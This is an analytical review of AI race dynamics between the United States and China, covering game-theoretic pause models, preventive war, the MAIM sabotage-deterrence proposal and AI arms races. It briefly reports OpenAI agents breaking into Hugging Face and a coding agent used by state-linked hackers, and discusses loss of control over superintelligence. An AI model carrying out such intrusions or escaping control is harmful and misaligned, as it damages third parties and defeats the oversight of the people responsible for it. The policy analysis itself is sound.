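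They also describe a case in which racing seems rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will then build one, even though doing so risks everyone's survival. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, holding back would become the safer choice.

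Their argument is weakest where it assumes that a state would not want to be the only one with superintelligence. Suppose mutual restraint leaves things as they are, and losing control would be nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A country would still expect to gain by racing alone if it thought the chance of losing control was below 10 percent. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that democracies could use a lead to make the technology safe, the leader's risk might be that low, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

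The danger to democracy is also a weak deterrent, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would hold the power. Leaders would find it harder to dismiss the other two dangers, war and an uncontrolled superintelligence, because either would also harm the government that started the race.

### Putting numbers on a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers formulas for when a country should pause. The payoff from a safe win is 1, and every other payoff is relative to that. The formulas use these quantities:

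- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, which falls on both countries.
- W is the winner's advantage. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
- P is a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It is one half for equal rivals and higher for a country that is ahead.
- s is the safety level of a country that races, meaning the chance that its victory does not end in catastrophe. A country that pauses has a safety level of 1.
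- σ is the noise in the contest. When it is low, the more capable or faster country nearly always wins.
- B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ.

A country should pause, provided that its rival pauses, when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × (1 − P) − 1.

It should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. For two equal rivals with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the boost B is 1.5. This raises the racer's chance of beating a paused rival from 50 percent to about 82 percent, but 15 percent of the racer's victories end in catastrophe. The first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second gives about 8.9.

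If C is below 1.6, each country races whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, so each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When W is 1, a government that considers losing control no worse than losing to its rival has a C of 0, and it races. If it thinks losing control would be worse than defeat by twice the value of victory, its C is 2 and it faces the trust dilemma. A C of 2 doesn't seem high for an outcome that could include human extinction.

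The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the value that C must reach for equal rivals as the assumptions change one at a time.

| Assumptions | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Noisier contest (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Lower risk when racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

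A smaller advantage for the winner makes both kinds of pause easier because countries gain less by racing. Whether the advantage would be large is therefore one of the most important questions about the race. Noise also helps, because a country has less reason to take risks for speed when speed does not reliably bring victory.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes the 15 percent risk and justifies it with surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the surveys did not cover how much riskier AI would be if a country raced to build it. The 15 percent figure also determines how much speed a country gains by racing, so lowering it makes racing both safer and less useful, which is why the two thresholds move in opposite directions in the last row of the table.

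American models are ahead of Chinese ones, so the case of unequal rivals may be more realistic. Suppose one country has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a country gains by racing. The leader then has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once C reaches about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so until C reaches about 3.6. Both countries therefore race when C is below about 1.4, only the follower races between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above that.

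Oddly, a country that "pauses" in the model can still win, because pausing means developing superintelligence as safely as possible. Under a real moratorium, it would not build superintelligence at all. If it paused while its rival raced, it would face the same risk of catastrophe and give up any chance of winning, so it would never pause alone, and the model's upper threshold would disappear.

The lower threshold is less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Suppose a mutual moratorium is worth half as much to each country as a safe win, and a country that breaks it is certain to win. With a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, keeping the moratorium is worthwhile once C reaches about 2.3, which is not far from 1.6. The model is therefore better evidence that countries could keep a mutual moratorium than that one would stop alone.

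*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that governments' estimates of C are rising. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that people had begun to worry about losing control, but they don't show how much advantage over a rival any government would give up to avoid it. President Trump's refusal to put "brakes" on AI suggests that his government would not give up much.

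### Racing towards shared ruin

Tan (2026) presents the most pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan argues that even an enormous risk of catastrophe would not deter countries from racing, because they would suffer the catastrophe no matter which of them caused it.

In a simple example, two countries could each deploy AGI at a cost of 10. There is an 80 percent chance that it will be safe, in which case the country that deploys first gets the whole prize. There is a 20 percent chance of ruin, in which case each country loses 1,000, so the expected loss for each is 200. A country faces this expected loss whether it deploys first or waits while its rival deploys, so the loss doesn't affect which option is better. Going first is better than coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5.

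If the country compared deploying AGI with a world in which nobody did, the 200 would count, and the prize would have to be worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Doubling the loss from ruin to 2,000 raises the upper limit to 512.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so the region grows and countries are no less willing to deploy.

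The danger can even speed countries up if each believes that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would have an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, going first reduces the country's expected loss by 50, and the reduction grows with the size of the loss from ruin. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It is the strongest argument for winning the race, and it may be correct for whichever competitor is the most careful. But when several competitors each believe they are the most careful, they all hurry, and most of them must be wrong.

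Verification has mixed effects in this model. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader can safely take its time. But near the end of the race, the country behind might learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, countries would wait as long as their joint interests require only if the loser received about 49 percent of the prize.

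Another remedy is to penalize only the country or company that deploys an unsafe system, because a penalty that rivals don't share does not cancel out. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. Tan predicts that a limited disaster alone would not slow the race, but this one also led to lawsuits against OpenAI and not its competitors.

### Why the models disagree

Tan's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. In the two tables at the start of this section, when Country 2 races, the greater danger in the trust dilemma lowers Country 1's payoff by 2 whether it races or holds back, so Country 1 still races. Once a rival is racing, then, the danger cancels out of the comparison in Abraham and colleagues' model, as it does in Tan's. But Abraham and colleagues also let the rival hold back, in which case a country can avoid the danger by holding back too.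 Tan's model excludes this possibility because it starts when the race is already under way.

For now, the two countries can probably still choose not to race, since neither government has clearly made superintelligence its goal. The models that include mutual restraint therefore seem more accurate. Tan's model would fit better if one country were about to deploy a superintelligence and the other knew it. Together, the models suggest that an agreement will be harder to reach the longer governments wait.

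They also disagree about whether information helps, but they mean different kinds. Katzke and Futerman want each country to know whether the other is keeping an agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied what happens when rivals know each other's skill. Learning that China had closed its largest training projects would reassure an American president, while learning that China was three weeks behind might alarm the same president. Inspectors may not be able to report on a country's compliance without revealing something about its skill.

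None of these models can establish what governments believe about the prize or the danger. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president may care more about the next election than about the national interest, and a company may care more about its next round of funding. Real people may also not choose the strategy that works best in a model.

### What people do in an experimental race

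Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and also earned more money in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the experiment's currency.

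Unsafe choices increased the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk after winning.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it did not. People in the 10 percent group, which was added later, behaved differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to one caption, people made more unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the regression estimates point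 to fewer.

The more interesting findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants tended to copy their rivals. In the simpler versions of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice in one round more than doubled the odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice in the next. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also made more unsafe choices later.

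Copying is the best supported of these findings, but some doubt remains. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the kind of regression they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that regression, the estimated effect of a rival's unsafe choice was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

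The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had just chosen safe development. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates weakly suggested the opposite effect.

We cannot judge how likely the United States and China are to race from how pairs of strangers played for small sums. Governments have advisers, months to decide and ways to negotiate, all of which the players lacked. A player could lose only the money from the task, while a government might lose a war or control of an AI system. The payoffs also favoured recklessness more than a prisoner's dilemma does, because pairs earned twice as much per round when both players chose unsafe development as when both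 chose safe development.

Most importantly, a reckless player in the experiment could ruin only their own result, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger both countries. The experiment therefore cannot test whether shared danger encourages restraint, which is the main question on which the models differ. Raising the maximum penalty risk from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect, which is a small reason for caution about relying on penalties that fall only on the reckless player.

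The experiment is most useful as evidence about how people tend to respond to a rival's recklessness. Leaders may also respond with recklessness of their own, even when a calm calculation would favour waiting. If so, a government that appears to be racing could provoke a response before anyone has worked out whether racing is worthwhile.

Simulation games are more realistic but provide weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, participants act as the leaders of governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025), which draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games, reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, although these did not always hold. This fits a trust dilemma, in which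 agreements are attractive but fragile. However, the games had no control groups, and their designers had already decided how dangerous AI would be and what racing would achieve. Players who learn from the rules that a race may end in catastrophe have good reason to negotiate, even if real governments would not.

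## Decisive advantage and the incentive to strike first

The results of the formal models of the race depend on the size of the winner's advantage, but the models can't be used to estimate it. If superintelligence would let its owner rule the world, a country falling behind might attack its rival while it still could. If the advantage were smaller, an attack would make little sense, though a frightened government might launch one anyway.

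### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. Mateusz notes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis that Bostrom had in mind "complete world domination". An economic lead gives a country much less power than that. If AI doubled the size of the American economy while China's didn't grow, the United States could buy more weapons and negotiate better trade deals, but it still couldn't decide who governs China. A temporary military lead isn't enough either. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, but gave it no power over the rest of the world.

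Nuclear weapons make complete domination especially difficult, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities, so invading it is extremely dangerous however rich or well armed the invader is. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Despite its superiority, the United States has not even been able to persuade North Korea to stop developing them.

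Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A country that led in AI might therefore get its way over a disputed island, but not over whether a rival government survives.

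Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an advantage that lets a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from "strategic monopoly", an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against China, Russia or the United States.

Mateusz argues that even enormous superiority may not be enough, citing the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These wars show how hard it is to remake another country without losing too many lives or too much money. But they offer less reassurance to a government worried about its own survival, since the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks.

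### From fast research to a disarming strike

The usual account of how superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage begins with an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

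In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that an intelligence explosion could widen even a gap of months.

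Stealing a model would probably shorten a rival's lead without erasing it. The thief would need enough chips to run many copies of the model, and if the original were improving every week, a stolen copy would soon be out of date. But the stolen copy could also do research, which would speed up the thief's progress. A country that wanted a long lead would have to keep its models secret while they were most worth stealing.

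Turning research into weapons also takes time. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, thousands of small decisions and soldiers who know how to use it. He suspects that the largest military gains from AGI may go to whichever country makes its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as intelligence. Advanced robots might eventually remove much of this delay, but countries would have to build them first. Cyberweapons involve much less delay because they are mostly software.

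To be decisive, the new weapons would have to defeat a rival's nuclear forces. The three most commonly discussed ways to do this are destroying those forces in a surprise attack, shooting down whatever they launch, and disabling their command systems.

**Destroying the weapons.** Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines and on trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find them by analysing data from many sensors. An attacker would then have to destroy nearly all of them at once. If a rival had 50 launchers and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 50 would be only about 61 percent, assuming the attempts were independent. In reality, one good sensor might expose every launcher, or one software error might make every strike fail, and the attacker could not run a realistic test to find out which.

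The defender can use decoys and random movements to make its weapons harder to target. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively, out of reach of enemy ships.

A much better missile defence would have to cope with decoys and with hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields.

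A cyberattack could, in principle, stop a government from ordering a launch. Much of the command equipment already has no connection to outside networks, and governments could isolate it more thoroughly. They could also use printed tables of random codes, which a hacker can't read remotely. Even after a successful attack, communications would probably recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, though other problems might then be more serious than nuclear weapons.

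He concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. This seems right, but it depends on the defender having time to prepare. A country that discovers its submarines are visible can't move them into a lake within days. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon mentions missiles that accept no instructions after launch, so a hacker couldn't redirect them, but nobody could call them back either. Hiding nuclear bombs in foreign cities would be even more dangerous.

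AI could therefore make nuclear deterrence less stable without ending it. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. A small improvement in one country's ability to destroy the other's missiles could make that fear much worse.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

A country makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to attack. War is destructive, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on whatever the war would have decided. Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why even rational rivals might fail to agree, and Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

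Suppose two equally strong countries have to divide something worth 100 today and 400 in the future. The winner of a war today would take all 500. Each country has an even chance of winning and would lose 50 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 500 − 50, or 200, to each. A peaceful, even split would give each country 250, so both prefer it.

Now suppose one of them, the leader, is about to build superintelligence and would then win a war 95 percent of the time. Fighting in the future would be worth 0.95 × 400 − 50, or 330, to the leader, so it would never let the follower keep more than 70 of the future 400. Even if the leader gave up everything today, the follower could count on at most 100 + 70, or 170, which is less than the 200 it can expect from attacking now.

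| Outcome | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 200 | 200 |
| Even split today and in the future | 250 | 250 |
| Best peace the follower can count on | 330 | 170 |

The leader would promise an even split to avoid the war. But once it had superintelligence, it would gain by breaking the promise, and the follower knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Better information about each other's intentions wouldn't help, because neither side is mistaken about anything. An agreement that stopped the leader from building superintelligence would help, if the follower could check that the leader was keeping it.

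Doubt about whether superintelligence will shift the balance of power also makes peace easier. Suppose the two countries split today's 100 evenly, and the follower expects to get half of the future if the balance stays the same and 70 if it shifts. The follower will attack only if it thinks the chance of a shift is above about 38 percent. If the leader gives the follower all 100 today, that threshold rises to about 77 percent.

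The incentive to attack also depends on the cost of war. If fighting would cost each country 150, as it might between nuclear powers, attacking today would be worth only 100 to the follower. Peace could be worth as much as 270, because the leader would also concede more in the future to avoid a costlier war. A full-scale preventive war between the United States and China would therefore be very hard to justify, even for a government that expected to lose the race.

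Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and decided against them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States thought seriously about crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and after China tested its first bomb in 1964, the United States accepted a nuclear-armed China. But it kept an enormous nuclear advantage over China for decades, whereas a government facing a hostile superintelligence might expect to have no deterrent left.

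The speed of the shift in power matters because a leader can compensate its rival more easily for a series of small changes than for one large one. This counts against Sarah Kreps's argument, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Kreps reasons that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would give governments more time to misjudge each other. A shorter period would leave less time for mistakes, but it would also make the shift more sudden and leave less time to negotiate over it.

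### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent the shift in power. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because each could destroy the other in retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. Rivals would have reason to do this even if they trusted the state's intentions, because the state might lose control of the AI it built.

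*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could escalate against a rival's AI project. Its spies would begin by reading the developer's internal messages. If the project looked dangerous, hackers or disloyal employees could quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. The state would then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on the data centre, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

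Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building on the surface and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, place large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last recommendation resembles the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

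If MAIM worked, it would solve the commitment problem, since neither country would become strong enough to break its promises. But it can work only if each country can see what its rival is doing, recognise when the rival has gone too far, stop it, and avoid starting a larger war in the process. Critics doubt that countries could meet any of these four conditions.

Data centres are easy to see from space, but it is hard to tell what happens inside them. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a country might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers often fail to predict what their own next model can do, so foreign spies would probably do worse. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis objects that this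 is circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. According to Abecassis, Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which Hendrycks expects would take months and be noticeable. But developers automate research gradually, and one could approach full automation without taking any single step that seemed to justify a war. Abecassis also thinks an intelligence explosion might be too fast to interrupt. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. A line this early would deny countries some of the benefits of advanced AI and rule out much of the development that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

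Whether sabotage would work depends on whether the goal is to delay a project or stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can often return to a copy made before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but didn't stop it. He acknowledges the sample is small.

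Sabotage that only delays a rival may be enough for a country that wants to avoid falling behind, since a six-month delay can erase a six-month lead. Abecassis treats delay as a failure, which it would be if the aim were to prevent superintelligence. In another reply to the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND say a country losing the race might accept retaliation against its own AI projects, because it would be trading "its rook for an opponent's queen", as Mueller later put it. In that case, a threat to retaliate in kind would do little to protect the leader.

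The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh the danger of an American superintelligence against that of nuclear war, and might reasonably choose to wait. If China did attack, the United States might not know who was responsible. It might also blame China for an accidental fault. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the unpredictability of training runs an advantage because it helps conceal sabotage. But it would also make a nervous government more likely to mistake an ordinary software bug for sabotage.

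Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids these difficulties because it responds to the launch of weapons, which is sudden and visible. MAIM would respond to research that might later produce a weapon. A state may therefore have to strike first to carry out its threat, even though most countries today see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal concedes that the nuclear version is much more stable, but argues that large AI projects are still vulnerable enough for rivals to deter them, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable. This seems a fair description of what states could do to each other, but it is a much less convincing reason to expect that they would go no further.

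### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) centres on resilience. Under this plan, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever military uses of AI its adversaries invent. The plan would not require anyone to win the race or slow it down.

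Defending data centres against sabotage conflicts directly with MAIM, under which they are supposed to stay vulnerable. A rival has less reason to attempt sabotage that would probably fail. But a rival that believed superintelligence would bring world domination might find a well-defended American project more frightening, and attack before the defences were finished. Resilience is safer where it protects a country's ability to survive its rival's success in building superintelligence. A Chinese government confident in its submarines would have less reason to bomb an American data centre, and securing the submarines would not threaten the United States in any new way.

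### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI reads them as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Burdette seems to think the overall chance is low. In 2025, he, Mueller and two other RAND colleagues published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

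Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it were losing the race. It might prefer to let American companies do the difficult research and then copy the results, in which case destroying their laboratories would be self-defeating. It might expect to put AGI to use faster than the United States does. Or it might doubt that Washington could control a system that a private company had built. He also stresses that leaders will act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Fearon considers a disarming strike practically impossible, but a government could still attack out of fear of one if its advisers said it was possible.

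Neither government currently seems to hold the beliefs that would justify a strike. The chip sales to China suggest that Washington doesn't, and Abecassis notes that there have been no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Secret sabotage might be going on, though, and it seems a much more likely form of preventive attack than missiles because it takes few resources and the attacker can deny it. Mueller points out that when an attack takes few enough resources, even a small chance of success can make it worth trying.

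Leaders have little reason to slow down or negotiate unless they believe in superintelligence, but believing in it also gives them more reason to fear a rival's project and consider attacking it. Warnings to governments would be less likely to encourage a strike if, besides the enemy's coming dominance, they stressed that a government could lose control of its own AI and that a nuclear power is difficult to disarm.

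## How rivalry over AI becomes a weapons race

A government that fears its rival's AI project is more likely to buy weapons than to attack, because buying weapons is legal and much less dangerous in the short run. Critics of the race to superintelligence expect rival countries to build and automate weapons on a large scale because each worries about what the other's AI will make possible.

### Arms races and technology races

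States are in an arms race when they build up their weapons largely because of each other's weapons. A government that buys drones to fight rebels is not in an arms race, and neither are two countries that happen to replace old tanks in the same year.

A race to build a general technology brings mostly peaceful benefits. Around 1900, Britain and Germany competed in both chemicals and battleships. Better German dyes took customers from British manufacturers, while new German battleships threatened the sea routes that brought Britain its food. Competition over AI has so far been mostly commercial, like the competition over dyes, but a system that helps chemists may also have military uses.

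The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He wants the superpowers to agree on AI arms control, which he thinks would also relieve the pressure on the companies. His precedent is the period after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly convincing, because limits on large AI models would affect hospitals and software companies as well as armies, whereas limits on missiles placed little burden on civilians.

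### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can end up threatening each other. Suppose a country buys missiles to deter an invasion. Its neighbour can't be sure that this is their only purpose, so it buys missiles too, and the first country may then be less safe than before it bought any.

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. A country that can protect itself with fortresses doesn't frighten its neighbours, because fortresses can't be used to invade. The worst case is when attacking is easier and the weapons look alike. A peaceful country then has to prepare in the same way as an aggressor, because it's too dangerous to wait to find out whether its neighbour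 is peaceful.

AI makes it much harder to tell peaceful preparation from military preparation. A data centre that trains a model to read medical scans could also train one to pick out targets, and it would look the same from the outside. A government therefore couldn't prove its peaceful intentions by building a data centre that looks peaceful.

AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore disagree about which of them is stronger. Both might then go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had compromised its weapons. Generals who can't measure a rival's strength tend to assume the worst, so uncertainty about AI may lead governments to arm more than the AI itself would justify.

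It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. Some analysts fear AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, but it could also help defenders find flaws in their software before anyone exploits them. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might make conflict less likely by helping to monitor arms control agreements.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described arms races with two equations:

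dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left sides are the rates at which two countries' armaments grow. The other quantities are:

- x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, such as their annual military spending.
- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each country back.
- g and h are the pressures to arm that have nothing to do with the other side's current weapons. Richardson called them grievances, and they include ambitions and old quarrels.

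Armaments level off only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose the two countries are identical, with a and b equal to 1, so that ab is 1, and g and h equal to 10. If k and l are 0.5, kl is 0.25 and armaments level off. If k and l are 1.5, kl is 2.25 and armaments grow faster and faster. The table shows each country's level of armament if both start from nothing.

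| Years | Stable case (k = l = 0.5) | Runaway case (k = l = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 34 |
| 5 | 18 | 224 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,948 |

The runaway case can't continue for long in reality, because the countries would go to war, run out of money or change their policies. In the stable case, each country ends up with an arms level of 20. If each had ignored the other's weapons, it would have ended up with 10, so half of its arms are a reaction to its rival.

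AI could raise k and l by making each country fear its rival's hidden capabilities. The race becomes a runaway once both are above 1. AI could also lower a and b, because cheap autonomous weapons would each be less of a burden. If a and b fall from 1 to 0.6 in the stable case, the race remains stable because ab is 0.36, which is greater than 0.25. But each country now levels off at 100 instead of 20.

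Richardson found that his model closely fitted the military budgets of the European powers between 1909 and 1913, but that is very little data. Later studies of American and Soviet spending often found that a country's own budget from the previous year predicted its current budget better than its rival's spending did. The model is most useful for separating arming in reaction to a rival from arming for other reasons, since the two look alike from outside.

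### General models as weapons

AI rivalry could lead to weapons partly because commercial models also have military uses. An army can sort documents with the same kind of model a law firm uses, and write code with the same kind a software company uses. Companies competing for customers therefore increase their countries' military potential, even if nobody has decided to start an arms race. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are already entering defence work, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have fought publicly over the terms of such use.

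Cyber operations are the clearest case, because a system that can find flaws in software can help someone fix or exploit them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not military systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers didn't need a Chinese military AI programme for this because they could use an American company's tool.

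Cyber operations also involve an especially difficult security dilemma. To learn whether a rival is planning an attack, a country may have to break into the rival's networks. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage, as Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Nor can a rival learn much about a country's intentions from its budget. The Pentagon's 2025 request of about $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", for example, covered both protecting its own networks and operating in other people's.

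States were hacking each other long before language models existed, and they would continue even if AI stopped improving. But each new general model can make hacking cheaper, whether or not its developer wants it to.

### Pressure to decide faster

Speed is a separate reason to automate. Suppose 40 drones will reach a warship in two minutes, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 12 shots, so at least 28 drones will get through. A navy that expects such an attack will want the ship to fire without waiting for approval. Its rival may respond by sending more drones and letting them coordinate without human help, and both navies could honestly describe every step as self-defence.

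The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. One example is the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980 and which can detect and shoot down missiles automatically. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

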